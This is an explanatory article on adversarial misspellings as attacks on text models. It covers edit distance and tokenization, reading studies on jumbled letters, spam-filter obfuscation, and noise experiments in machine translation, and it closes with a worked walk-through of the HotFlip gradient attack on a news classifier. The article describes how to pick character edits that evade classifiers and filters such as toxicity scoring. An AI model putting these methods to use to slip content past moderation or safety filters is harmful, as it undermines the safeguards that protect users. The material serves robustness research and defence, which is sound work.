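# Typos, misspellings and character-level edits as natural-looking adversarial perturbations of text

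## Why attacks on text imitate human spelling errors

Adversarial misspellings are small changes to the letters of a text that cause errors in a computer model but don't stop people from reading the text correctly. The model may be a text classifier, which sorts texts into classes such as spam and ordinary mail, a translation system, or a large language model like those behind chatbots. Spammers were already misspelling words to get past filters in the early 2000s. Researchers began to study the subject seriously around 2017. By then, neural networks (models that learn from examples by adjusting many internal numbers) had become the usual tool for processing language. Some researchers were concerned about people who misspell words on purpose, and others about the far larger number who do so by accident.

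### From pixels to letters

The idea of an adversarial example comes from image recognition. It means an input that somebody has altered so that a model gets it wrong although a person would still read it correctly. The set of changes is the perturbation. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, give the usual definition. For a classifier F and an input x, which in the case of an image is a list of pixel values, the attacker looks for an x′ such that

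x′ = x + Δx, with ‖Δx‖ₚ < ε and F(x′) ≠ F(x).

Here Δx is the perturbation and ε is the upper limit on its size. The double bars stand for one of several measures of size: the largest change to any single pixel (L∞), the straight-line distance (L2), or the number of pixels that change (L0). An attacker who wants a specific wrong answer t replaces the last condition with F(x′) = t.

The formula doesn't refer to human perception, but for images ε accounts for it. If every pixel stays very close to its old value, nobody can see the difference, so the picture still shows the same thing. This doesn't work for text, because letters are discrete and an *a* can't be changed by a small Δx. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) add in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable, however small the change. A small change can also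 greatly alter the meaning, as when one letter turns *now* into *not*. Zhang and colleagues stress this difficulty in their survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019).

Attackers cannot hide changes to text, so they need changes that readers will excuse. Some replace words with synonyms or rephrase whole sentences, but this requires a source of good synonyms and often produces odd prose. Misspelling words is easier, because readers mentally correct the errors. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) lists "human errors" as a separate class of alteration, intended to disguise the altered text as bad writing.

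How an attacker finds the right letter to change depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model's internal parameters and its gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each input number changed slightly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. Gao and colleagues think black-box attacks are more realistic, and their example is Perspective, a Google service that rates comments for toxicity. Anyone can submit a comment and see the rating, but the model is on Google's servers.

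### Four edits and a way to count them

A character-level edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character, or swaps two neighbouring ones. The word *doctor* will do for all four.

| Edit | *doctor* becomes | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | docttor | 1 |
| Deletion | docor | 1 |
| Replacement | dictor | 1 |
| Swap | doctro | 2 |

Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. *Hello* and *Helo* are at distance 1 because deleting one *l* is enough. *Hello* and *Haloo* are at distance 2 because the *e* has to be replaced with *a* and the second *l* with *o*. Swapping two adjacent letters counts as two edits because no single operation does it. Changing *doctor* to *doctro* requires either replacing both of the last two letters or deleting the *r* and inserting it one place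 earlier.

For longer strings, a program finds the minimum number of edits by filling in a grid, where cell d(i, j) holds the distance between the first i letters of one word and the first j letters of the other. Along the edges, turning i letters into nothing takes i deletions, and turning nothing into j letters takes j insertions. Every other cell is the smallest of three numbers: d(i−1, j) + 1, for a deletion; d(i, j−1) + 1, for an insertion; and d(i−1, j−1), plus 1 if the two current letters differ. The last cell gives the distance between the full words. Attackers like this measure because it restores something like ε, a limit they can set and check automatically. However, research on reading shows that it is a poor measure of how much an edit bothers readers.

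### What a model receives when a letter is wrong

A person who reads *doctro* recognizes it as a misspelling of *doctor*. A model's input depends on how the word is divided into tokens, the units in which the model takes in text.

A word-level model treats each whole word as a token. It has a fixed vocabulary and stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each entry. *Doctro*, *docor* and *dictor* have no entries, so the model replaces each of them with the same placeholder, which all unknown words share, and the meaning of the original word is lost. Gao and colleagues note that the placeholder's embedding is probably very different from the original word's, and they designed their attack, DeepWordBug, to cause this substitution.

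An edit can easily turn a word into a string outside the vocabulary, because few possible strings are words. The alphabet allows 26⁷ strings of seven letters, about 8 billion. Even if all the words in a 50,000-word dictionary had seven letters, only about one string in 160,000 would be a word. A larger dictionary makes little difference. *Techniques for Automatically Correcting Words in Text* (Kukich, 1992), a survey of spelling correction, gives the usual range as 25,000 to more than 250,000 entries. With 250,000 seven-letter words, about one string in 32,000 would be a word.

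The argument holds for random strings but is too strong for misspellings, which are by construction close to a real word, because real words cluster together. Kukich cites an estimate that at least 16% of single typing errors produce another valid word, and short, common words have the most neighbours of this kind. Unlike someone who mistypes by accident, an attacker can choose an edit that doesn't produce another word. *Doctor* has 337 different strings within one character-level edit, and *doctors* is the only common English word among them.

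Most current language models use subwords, in which a tokenizer keeps frequent words whole and cuts rarer strings into pieces so that no string is entirely unknown. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, gives the example of mBERT, a multilingual version of Google's language model BERT, whose tokenizer keeps *doctor* as one token but cuts *doctro* into *doc* and *tro*. The model no longer receives the token it has learnt most about. *TokSuite* reports that tokenizers which favour complete words tend to be more vulnerable to such noise than those that use smaller pieces throughout, because one wrong character splits a familiar word into unfamiliar parts. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) found that even with correct spelling, language models generally do better when every word in the input stays whole, though part of that gap may exist because texts with rare words are harder.

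A character-level model takes each letter as a token. When it receives *doctro*, it still has all six letters of *doctor*, but in a different order from the one in training. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, explain why this design need not be the safest. An attacker can do little to a word-level model except turn words into the same placeholder for unknown words. Against subword and character models, nearly every edit produces a distinct input, so the attacker can try them all and keep the most damaging one.

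Large models trained on enough text do learn to connect the variants of a word. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) explains that a model has to learn the same word's spelling many times over, because it needs different token sequences to tell the word's forms apart. Models have learned this quite well for correctly spelled text. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, handles Chinese text well even when it is split into single characters instead of the usual tokens. Unusual tokenization alone is therefore not a serious problem, but a misspelling is harder to handle because it also changes the letters.

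### How people misspell

The four edits appear in Damerau's *A technique for computer detection and correction of spelling errors* (1964), which described a program that compared each word with a dictionary. If there was no match, the program treated the word as having exactly one mistake: a wrong letter, a missing letter, an extra letter or a single transposition. It correctly identified over 95% of such errors in garbled text. The assumption of one mistake per word was based on Damerau's finding, reported by Kukich, that about 80% of misspelt words contained a single error of these four types.

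The 80% figure has become a rule of thumb, but it varies considerably with the kind of text. Kukich reports that only 6% of 50,000 misspellings in one study of databases contained more than one error, compared with 31% in a study of handwritten student essays. Errors in the first letter range from 1.4% in a small collection of typing errors to 15% in typed conversations. The common belief that people seldom get the first letter wrong holds for most of these collections, but less well for hurried chat.

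Typing errors also depend on the keyboard layout. In a large collection of mistyped letters described by Grudin (1983), 43% were immediately beside the right key in the same row and another 15% were next to it in the same column. So *dictor*, which replaces *o* with the neighbouring *i*, is a more believable slip than *dqctor*, although both are at edit distance 1 from *doctor*. *Teh* is a slip too, but *recieve* usually comes from a writer who believes it is right, and *nacherly*, for *naturally*, comes from spelling by ear. Kukich notes that phonetic errors distort words more than the other kinds do. An attack that makes one random edit per word imitates typing slips fairly well but barely captures the errors of poor spellers.

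How natural misspellings look also depends on how many a reader expects. Kukich gives error rates of about 0.05% of words in news agency copy, 1.5% to 2.5% in handwritten essays and 5% to 6% in typed conversations. An attacker who misspells two words in a twenty-word sentence has an error rate of 10%, higher than any of these. The figures predate widespread automatic correction, and readers today may well expect fewer mistakes in polished writing.

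### How people read what others misspell

Most papers on adversarial misspellings draw their justification, directly or indirectly, from a piece of internet folklore. A text that began circulating in September 2003 opened with "Aoccdrnig to a rscheearch at Cmabrigde Uinervtisy" and claimed that the order of letters in a word does not matter as long as the first and last are in place, because people read the word as a whole. Matt Davis, who worked on language at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, had not heard of any such research there and put up a web page to sort out which parts of the text were true.

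In *The Significance of Letter Position in Word Recognition*, a doctoral thesis at Nottingham, Rawlinson (1976) had adults and children read words with their letters in random order. Some conditions kept only the first and last letter in place, others the first two and last two, or the first four. Rawlinson concluded that readers identify middle letters largely independently of their position, and that larger units matter only at the beginnings and endings of words. In his summary, he calls these conclusions open to question and describes the thesis as a look at only one part of reading.

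The popular version made this a general rule, but when Davis followed the rule exactly, he produced *magltheuansr* from *manslaughter* and *hatospil* from *hospital*, in a sentence that most people will struggle to read. The circulating text is easy to read because of how its writer scrambled it. In the sentence containing "toatl mses", 8 of the 15 words are intact, mostly small grammatical words that show how the sentence is structured. Where letters move, they tend to move one place (*porbelm*, which is easier than *pborlem*), the sound of the word often survives, no scrambled word spells a different one, and the reader can guess what is coming. Without these features, a scrambled sentence may be ambiguous. Davis quotes the example "The sprehas had ponits and patles", which could be about sherpas with pitons and plates or seraphs with pintos and petals.

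Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, measured how much jumbled letters hinder reading. They tracked the eye movements of thirty Durham University students as they read eighty sentences. The altered sentences had swapped letters in every content word longer than four letters, which was about 40% of the words.

| Place of the swap | Example | Words a minute | Loss of speed |
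|---|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 | |
| Inside the word | probelm | 227 | 11% |
| At the end | problme | 189 | 26% |
| At the beginning | rpoblem | 163 | 36% |

(The manuscript of the paper prints 12% for inner letters, but Davis gives 11%, which matches 28 words out of 255.) The students answered questions about the sentences accurately, yet half of them said they had not understood a few words. The folklore correctly treats inner letters as the least important, but it is wrong to say they do not matter. It is also doubtful that people read "the word as a whole". Davis cites an experiment with words under visual noise in which readers did only as well as they would by recognising individual letters.

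The most awkward finding for attackers is how much replacing letters slows reading. Rayner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that replaced letters in words. Reading time doubled when lookalike letters were put inside the word (*pncblem*), tripled when the letters were dissimilar (*prkylem*), and quadrupled when the replacements came at the beginning (*fyoblem*). Those words contained up to two wrong letters each, and an attack may change only one word in a sentence, so it would slow a reader far less overall. Replacements should still be harder to read than swaps, even though edit distance counts a swap as 2 and a replacement as 1.

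Attack designers have used the finding that people can read words with scrambled inner letters, but have neglected the finding that scrambling slows reading. Pruthi and colleagues cite Rawlinson and Davis when they restrict their edits to the inner letters of words with at least four letters, so that people can still follow the sentence. (*Doctro* would break this rule because it moves the last letter.) The rule is sensible for swaps, but the evidence on scrambled letters does not cover replacements or insertions. *Word Form Matters* (2025), a recent paper on language models, cites Rayner and colleagues for the statement that recognition "remains stable" while the first and last letters stay intact, but omits the slowdown they measured in that case.

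Scrambling does so little harm partly because of properties of English. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti (2025) looked for words that become identical when the order of their inner letters is ignored, such as *form* and *from*. Sperduti hypothesized that such pairs are few and that their members appear in such different contexts that choosing between them is trivial. Sperduti also trained versions of BERT from scratch on clean and on scrambled Wikipedia text, and scrambling reduced performance less than expected. It seems that a model trained on scrambled text can recover much of the information in letter order from the surrounding words.

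### Junk mail came first

Spammers already knew that a misspelling could get a word past early filters, which worked from lists of forbidden words. *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model* (Lee and Ng, 2005) gives the example of *mortgage* written as *m0rt gage*, which people read with little difficulty but most content-based filters failed to recognise. *Feature Extraction for Spam Classification* (Davy, 2004), a master's thesis from Dublin, had already used Rawlinson's finding to explain the trick, more than a decade before anyone made the same connection for neural networks.

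The tricks were common. *Novelty, Trends and Questions* (Graham-Cumming, 2004) analysed 28 million junk messages from July 2003 to April 2004 and found some kind of trickery in 80% of them, though that figure includes invisible text and other devices besides misspelling. It is less clear how well the misspellings worked. For *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* (American Scientist, 2007), Brian Hayes read some 10,000 junk messages and collected 113 spellings of "Viagra", then searched for them in the 88,324 junk messages he had received over three years. The ordinary spellings were by far the most frequent, and his filter caught nearly everything, whatever the spelling.

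By then filters had begun to learn from examples, and such filters can treat a disguised word as evidence of spam. Legitimate senders hardly ever put a 1 or an @ in the middle of a word, so a message that does is probably spam. Davy suggested using the presence of disguised words as a clue for the classifier, and Graham-Cumming observed that some spammers had noticed the problem. Spammers also had to keep the disguised words readable. One website counted about 600 billion billion spellings of the drug's name by allowing any character between the letters, but Hayes thought most of them illegible to both people and machines and estimated that at least a million or so were readable.

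### Three aims that pull apart

An attacker who wants to go unnoticed must fool the model, preserve the meaning of the text, and make the edit look like an ordinary writer's own misspelling (plausibility). Success at one doesn't imply success at another. *M0rt gage* gets past a word list and keeps its meaning, but nobody would take it for an honest mistake. *Slat* for *salt* is a plausible slip, but it changes the word. *Dqctor* keeps the meaning but looks odd. *Docttor* may look plausible to any reader and still have no effect on the model.

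Morris and colleagues define an adversarial example in text as a perturbation that achieves the attacker's goal and satisfies four kinds of constraint: meaning, grammar, overlap with the original (such as a cap on edit distance), and non-suspicion. Misspelling attacks break the grammar constraint but are supposed to satisfy the other three. According to Morris and colleagues, they preserve meaning only if readers can correct the misspellings, and they avoid suspicion only if the misspellings are few.

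Which constraints matter depends on the situation. A sentence that seems normal in a young child's homework may look suspicious in an academic paper. Sometimes the text does not need to look plausible. People who download an illegal copy of a book know that someone has altered the file to get it past a filter, and they do not mind as long as they can read it. The same is true of much junk mail and much evasion of censorship. Imitating honest typing errors is worthwhile only when a reader, or a filter trained to detect disguised text, might reject the text.

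*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi et al., 2023) distinguishes validity, whether people give the altered text the same label as the original, from naturalness, whether they suspect an alteration and can point to the altered words. Validity in this sense is a weaker requirement than preserving meaning, since a film review can lose half its content and remain plainly negative. Plausibility is narrower than naturalness because it concerns whether the oddity looks like the writer's own. Readers judged this in the 2022 evaluation of the ANTHRO attack.

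Restricting an attack to natural-looking changes can make it succeed much less often. Morris and colleagues examined TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms, and asked people whether its changes preserved the meaning. The average answer was 3.28 on a scale where 4 meant "agree". When they tightened the attack's constraints so that its output better satisfied human judges, its attack success rate, the share of originally correct predictions that it turned into wrong ones, fell from over 80% to under 20%. The size of the drop may differ for misspellings, but the reason for it still applies. An attack that can make any change will nearly always find one that works, so a success rate means little without the rules on what the attacker could change.

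## Real and artificial misspellings in machine translation (Belinkov and Bisk, 2018)

In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017, presented at a conference in 2018) measured how much random misspellings harm translation systems, even when no attacker is searching for the most damaging edit. They compared natural noise (errors people made) with synthetic noise (errors produced by a rule) and tested whether training a system on one kind protects it against the other.

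### Three systems and two sources of error

Belinkov and Bisk tested three systems on translating sentences from TED talks in French, German and Czech into English. Char2char takes single characters as input and output. Nematus works with subwords. CharCNN works with whole words but computes each word's embedding from its letters, using filters that respond to patterns up to six characters long. Belinkov and Bisk trained charCNN themselves and used published versions of the other two, for German and Czech only. None of the three replaces a misspelt input word with the placeholder for unknown words, so the loss of whole words cannot explain the results.

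Belinkov and Bisk had no collection of misspelt sentences with translations, so they built lists of real errors and inserted them into clean text. The French list covers 65,156 words and comes from Wikipedia editors' corrections, mostly of accents, confused homophones and wrong grammatical forms. The German list combines Wikipedia corrections with learners' writing and covers only 1,344 words. The Czech list covers 6,036 words from essays by non-native speakers. Listed words have between two and three recorded misspellings on average. Belinkov and Bisk replaced every listed word in the text with one of its misspellings, picked at random, which changed about 40% of the words in the French and German tests and 51% in the Czech one.

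Each misspelling is therefore real, but the resulting text isn't. Even in typed conversations, people misspell far fewer words than that.

The synthetic noise follows four rules.

| Noise | Rule | *noise* becomes | Words altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | exchange two neighbouring inner letters, once per word | nosie | four letters or more |
| Scrambled middle | shuffle everything between the first and last letter | nisoe | four letters or more |
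| Full scramble | shuffle all the letters | iones | all |
| Keyboard slip | replace one letter with one from a neighbouring key | noide | all |

Belinkov and Bisk change letters at random. They call the results black-box adversarial examples, but they never query a system to find the most harmful edits, and they use no gradients. Their scores therefore show the average harm from a very high rate of errors. An attacker who searches for harmful edits can do more damage with the same number of them. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, used gradients to choose edits and found that the resulting examples could be significantly stronger than black-box ones.

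### How far the scores fell

Belinkov and Bisk scored the translations from 0 to 100 with BLEU, which counts the short runs of words a machine translation shares with a human one. These are the scores for German.

| System | Clean text | Swap | Full scramble | Keyboard slip | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 34.8 | 9.3 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| char2char | 30.0 | 5.7 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 12.7 |
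| Nematus | 34.2 | 3.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 10.7 |

The columns for real and artificial errors are not comparable, so they don't show that real errors do less harm. The real errors affect four words in ten, while keyboard slips affect every word, including the short grammatical words that swaps leave alone. This wider coverage probably helps explain why Nematus scored below 1 on keyboard slips. Belinkov and Bisk had expected these to be much easier to handle than scrambling, since they leave most of the word intact.

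Swapping one pair of letters in each word did about as much harm as shuffling all the letters between the first and last. In French, charCNN scored 10.5 with swaps and 9.7 with shuffling; in Czech, it scored 6.6 and 6.7. The amount of disorder therefore affected these systems much less than it affects human readers, who find a word with one small swap easier to read than a thoroughly scrambled one.

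Belinkov and Bisk also tried the German version of the internet text about scrambled letters. A native speaker who had never seen it translated it easily. Nematus copied most of the scrambled words into its output unchanged, while char2char produced a grammatical sentence about "the most important features of the Cambridge Universtten", which has nothing to do with the original.

Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, tested several error rates, using similar lists of real errors and a newer type of model. The BLEU score fell from 34.2 to 32.7 when 2.4% of the German words were misspelt, to 27.9 at 9.7%, and to 12.5 at 39%. Across their three languages, each additional percentage point of misspelt words lowered the score by between about 0.4 and 0.7 points. An ordinary writer's typos would have made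 such a system somewhat worse, but it would take far more errors than most people make to produce the collapse in Belinkov and Bisk's table.

To test whether correcting the text before translation would help, Belinkov and Bisk ran text with real errors through Google's spelling checker, accepted its first suggestion each time and passed the result to Google Translate. In German this raised the score from 18.6 to 25.0, against 38.7 for clean text. French gained about five points. In Czech the score fell from 12.3 to 11.2, because the checker often offered a long list of possible word forms and the first was often wrong.

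### Ignoring the order of letters

If scrambling is the problem, a system can use a representation of words in which order doesn't count. Belinkov and Bisk built one called meanChar, which represents a word by the average of its letters' embeddings. For a word with letters c₁ to cₙ, the embedding is

v = (e(c₁) + e(c₂) + … + e(cₙ)) / n.

Addition gives the same result in any order, so *noise*, *nosie* and *iones* have the same v, and the system must translate all three identically. The same is true of *form* and *from*.

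In French, meanChar scored 34.3 on both clean and scrambled text, while CharCNN scored 42.5 on clean text but only 1.7 on fully scrambled text. German showed the same pattern, with meanChar about seven points below CharCNN on clean text. In Czech, meanChar scored only 3.7 even on clean text, possibly because Czech words take so many forms.

The method protects only against reordering. When a keyboard slip replaces one letter, v shifts by the difference between the two letters' embeddings divided by n, and a deletion changes both the sum and n. A system trained only on clean text has had no chance to learn what such shifts mean. In German, meanChar scored 3.3 with keyboard slips and 9.4 with real errors, both lower than charCNN.

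### Training on noisy text

The other remedy was to add errors to the training text without changing the correct translations. Belinkov and Bisk made one noisy copy of the training set for each kind of noise and trained a separate charCNN on each copy. To train on mixtures of noise, they picked one kind at random for each sentence. The German results show that this training gave only narrow protection.

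| Training text | Clean test | Swap | Full scramble | Keyboard slip | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.8 | 9.3 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| Swap | 32.7 | 34.8 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 13.4 |
| Full scramble | 33.7 | 33.4 | 33.6 | 3.0 | 14.5 |
| Keyboard slip | 32.9 | 10.1 | 1.2 | 33.3 | 13.9 |
| Real errors | 25.8 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 34.6 |
| Full scramble and keyboard slip | 32.0 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 31.2 | 15.6 |
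| All three of these kinds | 31.3 | 30.9 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 31.6 |

Training on one kind of noise almost eliminated the harm from that kind. Training on full scrambles also protected against swaps, which are a mild form of scrambling, but training on swaps didn't protect against full scrambles. Training on scrambles gave no protection against keyboard typos.

Training on synthetic errors gave almost no protection against real ones. The best synthetic mixture raised the score on real errors from 14.0 to 15.6, while training on real errors raised it to 34.6. The 34.6 is probably inflated, because the errors in the training and test texts came from the same list of roughly 3,400 German misspellings, and the model could learn many of them individually. Belinkov and Bisk acknowledge the overlap and checked that it did not reduce the share of unseen words in the test, but that check does not measure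 how the model would do on misspellings outside the list. Training on real errors also lowered the score on clean text by nine points.

The model trained on all three kinds of noise did best on average, and Belinkov and Bisk examined its filters to find out how. In a model trained on full scrambles, each filter weighted every position nearly equally, so the model had in effect learned to average, as meanChar does. The weights varied much more in models trained on keyboard slips or real errors, and the mixed model was in between. Belinkov and Bisk speculate that its filters specialise in different kinds of noise.

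### Why real errors are harder to imitate

Belinkov and Bisk sorted about 40 of the German errors by hand. About 34% spelled the word as it sounds, such as *Trozdem* for *Trotzdem* and *gekrigt* for *gekriegt*. Another 32% left out a letter, as in *erfaren* for *erfahren*. The rest included wrong verb forms, swapped letters (*Eltren* for *Eltern*) and extra letters. Even this small sample shows that the four rules don't cover some real errors, since none of them deletes a letter or accounts for pronunciation.

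Errors of sound need a rule that knows the language. *Tud* for *Tut* is a natural mistake in German because a final *d* is pronounced like a *t*, and the same rule would produce odd errors in English. Such a mistake can also give a valid word: *zieht* for *sieht* turns "sees" into "pulls", and a program that looks for unknown words won't notice. Wrong verb forms depend on grammar, so a rule for them has to know how the verb inflects. (Later attacks avoid the problem by collecting misspellings that people have actually written.)

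Omissions are much easier to imitate, and Karpukhin and colleagues showed that training on synthetic errors helps a model handle real ones. They left 60% of the training words unchanged and gave each of the others a random deletion, insertion, replacement or swap, with new errors on every pass through the data. At the highest level of real errors, the German score rose from 12.5 to 23.3, recovering about half of the loss caused by the errors. French recovered somewhat less and Czech only a fifth. Scores on clean text changed by less than one point.

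The details largely reconcile this result with Belinkov and Bisk's. When Karpukhin and colleagues took deletions out of the mixture, the German score fell to 15.0. Without swaps it was 23.1, hardly lower than with them. They suggest that deletions and insertions work because they change the distances between letters, so the filters must depend less on exact positions. Belinkov and Bisk had trained on swaps, scrambles and replacements, none of which changes a word's length. Synthetic noise can therefore protect against real errors if it includes the right kinds, but even the full mixture removed only half the damage in German.

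It made little difference for Reddit posts, where the score rose by half a point in one direction of translation and fell by half a point in the other. Misspellings are fairly rare there, and much of the difficulty comes from slang, new words and abbreviations such as *catho* for *catholique*. *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise* (Vaibhav, Singh and colleagues, 2019) therefore used artificial noise designed to imitate social media text as a whole.

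### Translation systems since then

Belinkov and Bisk's systems are long out of date. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, compared four generations of technology: OPUS models, which are small and translate between one pair of languages; NLLB, a system for 202 languages; Tower, a language model adapted for translation; and GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind early versions of ChatGPT. They misspelt between 10% and 100% of the words and scored the output with COMET, a neural network that estimates translation quality. A line fitted to the scores gives the number of points a system would lose if every word had an error. For German into English:

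| System | COMET on clean text | Swap | Deletion | Keyboard slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 88.2 | −65.8 | −54.2 | −64.5 |
| NLLB | 89.3 | −18.2 | −16.5 | −20.2 |
| Tower | 89.6 | −28.5 | −19.3 | −29.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.6 | −4.4 | −6.6 | −9.2 |

The systems are almost equal on clean text, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the difference. None of the open models used a technique designed to protect against misspellings. Their size and the number of languages they cover are not enough to explain the difference. When Peters and Martins added swaps, M2M, a multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters (its adjustable internal numbers), did nearly as badly as OPUS, while an NLLB model of about the same size held up well. Peters and Martins leave the cause open.

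More recently, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) studied language models and sentence encoders (models that turn a sentence into a list of numbers) in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*. Dropping whole words degraded very different models at nearly the same rate, but character-level errors degraded them at different rates, because one wrong letter makes the tokenizer split the word differently. After the same brief extra training, eight encoders that had differed widely followed nearly the same curve. How a model is trained may therefore matter more than its design, though this might not hold for translation.

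Peters and Martins also tested real errors in the sentences where people had made them, which Belinkov and Bisk could not do. They compared translations of social media posts, mostly from Twitter, with translations of hand-corrected versions. In German, where about 9% of the words needed correction, the errors lowered the estimated quality of OPUS's translations by 4.0 points and of GPT-3.5's by only 1.3. Correcting the spelling before translation is also much less useful than it was. When at least half the words of an English text contained artificial errors, a neural corrector raised OPUS's score for translation into French by more than 40 COMET points, but it made GPT-3.5's translations slightly worse.

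GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and stronger models can handle much worse text. *Word Form Matters* cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 accurately reconstructed words under extreme scrambling, the condition that had reduced Belinkov and Bisk's systems to a score of about 1. Mistakes in the instruction to a language model can also affect its translations, but *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues, 2025) found that these mistakes caused less variation in quality than the choice of instruction did.

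Smaller open models still have trouble with misspellings. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 translate sentences with three kinds of error: random edits, edits modelled on how people type, and real changes from Wikipedia's edit history. With 10% of the words altered, the scores were almost identical, between 35.2 and 35.5. With 70% altered, the model scored 29.7 on the imitated typing errors, 24.2 on the random edits and 22.5 on the real changes. Zhao and colleagues argue that models handle realistic errors better because similar ones occur in their training text. That fits the result for imitated typing errors, but in translation the real changes did the most harm. One likely reason is that the Wikipedia list also includes edits that replaced a word with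 one of different meaning, and correcting the spelling can't recover the original word.

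## Choosing letters by gradient (HotFlip, 2018)

Belinkov and Bisk picked their misspellings at random and altered 40% or more of the words. An attacker who can see inside a model can do serious damage with far fewer edits by calculating which letters matter most. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018) showed how to do this for a classifier that reads text letter by letter. The white-box attack runs the model once, calculates the gradients once, and uses them to estimate how much harm every possible one-letter replacement would do.

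### Estimating the effect of one letter

A network works with numbers, so each character enters it as a one-hot vector. This is a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet, where the entry for the character in the text is 1 and the rest are 0. If the alphabet were only *a*, *g*, *l*, *o* and *p*, then *a* would be (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and *o* would be (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). Replacing one character with another, which HotFlip calls a flip, means adding the difference between the two vectors. To turn *a* into *o*, the attacker adds

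v = (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) − (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) = (−1, 0, 0, 1, 0)

at that position and leaves the other positions alone.

The attacker wants the flip that most increases the loss J, which measures how wrong the model's output is. For a classifier, J is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class, so J is near 0 when the model is confident and right. Training lowers J by adjusting the model's parameters. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and raises J by adjusting the text, using the same kind of derivatives. For a small change v,

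J(x + v) ≈ J(x) + ∇J(x) · v.

The gradient ∇J(x) holds one derivative for every character of the alphabet at every position, including characters that aren't in the text. Write D(i, b) for the derivative that belongs to character b at position i. Because v is −1 for the old character a, +1 for the new character b and 0 everywhere else, the product comes down to a subtraction:

estimated change in J = D(i, b) − D(i, a).

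Suppose the text is the single word *goal*, the correct class is Sports, and the derivatives are as follows. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Position | *a* | *g* | *l* | *o* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (now *g*) | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 2 (now *o*) | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 (now *a*) | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 4 (now *l*) | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

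Changing the *a* to *o* has an estimated effect of 0.5 − (−0.6) = 1.1, the largest of the sixteen possible flips, so the attacker writes *gool*. The highest single derivative is the 0.6 for *p* in the last position, but changing *l* to *p* gives only 0.6 − (−0.4) = 1.0. If J was 0.2 before the flip, its estimated value afterwards is 1.3, so the estimated probability of Sports falls from 82% to 27%.

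Trying all sixteen flips on the model would be easy, but a text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 13,800 possible flips. The estimate still needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network.

### Insertions, deletions and several edits

HotFlip treats insertions and deletions as series of flips. The network reserves a fixed number of places for each word and fills the unused ones with padding. Inserting an *s* into *goal* to make *gosal* pushes the later letters along one place, so *a* becomes *s*, *l* becomes *a*, and the first piece of padding becomes *l*. Deleting the *a* to make *gol* takes two flips, from *a* to *l* and from *l* to padding. HotFlip adds the estimates for the separate flips and divides the sum by √(2N), where N is the number of flips, because long series could otherwise get high scores just by having more terms.

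One edit is often not enough, and edits affect one another, so the attacker has to recalculate the gradient after each. A greedy search makes the best flip, recalculates and repeats, which can commit it to a first edit that combines badly with later ones. Beam search keeps the b most promising sequences of edits at every step, extends each of them, and again keeps the best b. For three edits c₁, c₂ and c₃, the score is

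estimate of c₁ on x₀ + estimate of c₂ on x₁ + estimate of c₃ on x₂,

where x₀ is the original text, x₁ the text after the first edit and x₂ the text after the second. With b = 10 and 20 edits, the search needs about 200 forward passes and as many backward ones. Calculating the exact loss for every flip at every step would take nearly 2.8 million forward passes on the 200-character text.

### The attack on a news classifier

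Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on AG News, a collection of short news texts in four classes: World, Sports, Business, and Science/Technology. Their classifier builds a representation of each word from its letters and processes the words in order. The attacker could change up to 10% of the characters in a text but could not turn a word into another word in the vocabulary, a rule meant to preserve the meaning.

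With a beam size of 10, HotFlip fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the texts, even counting only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence. Greedy search did worse, especially at high confidence. A black-box attack that queried the classifier with random letter changes did worst, but it was a weak baseline, so the comparison doesn't show whether gradients beat a well-planned query-based search.

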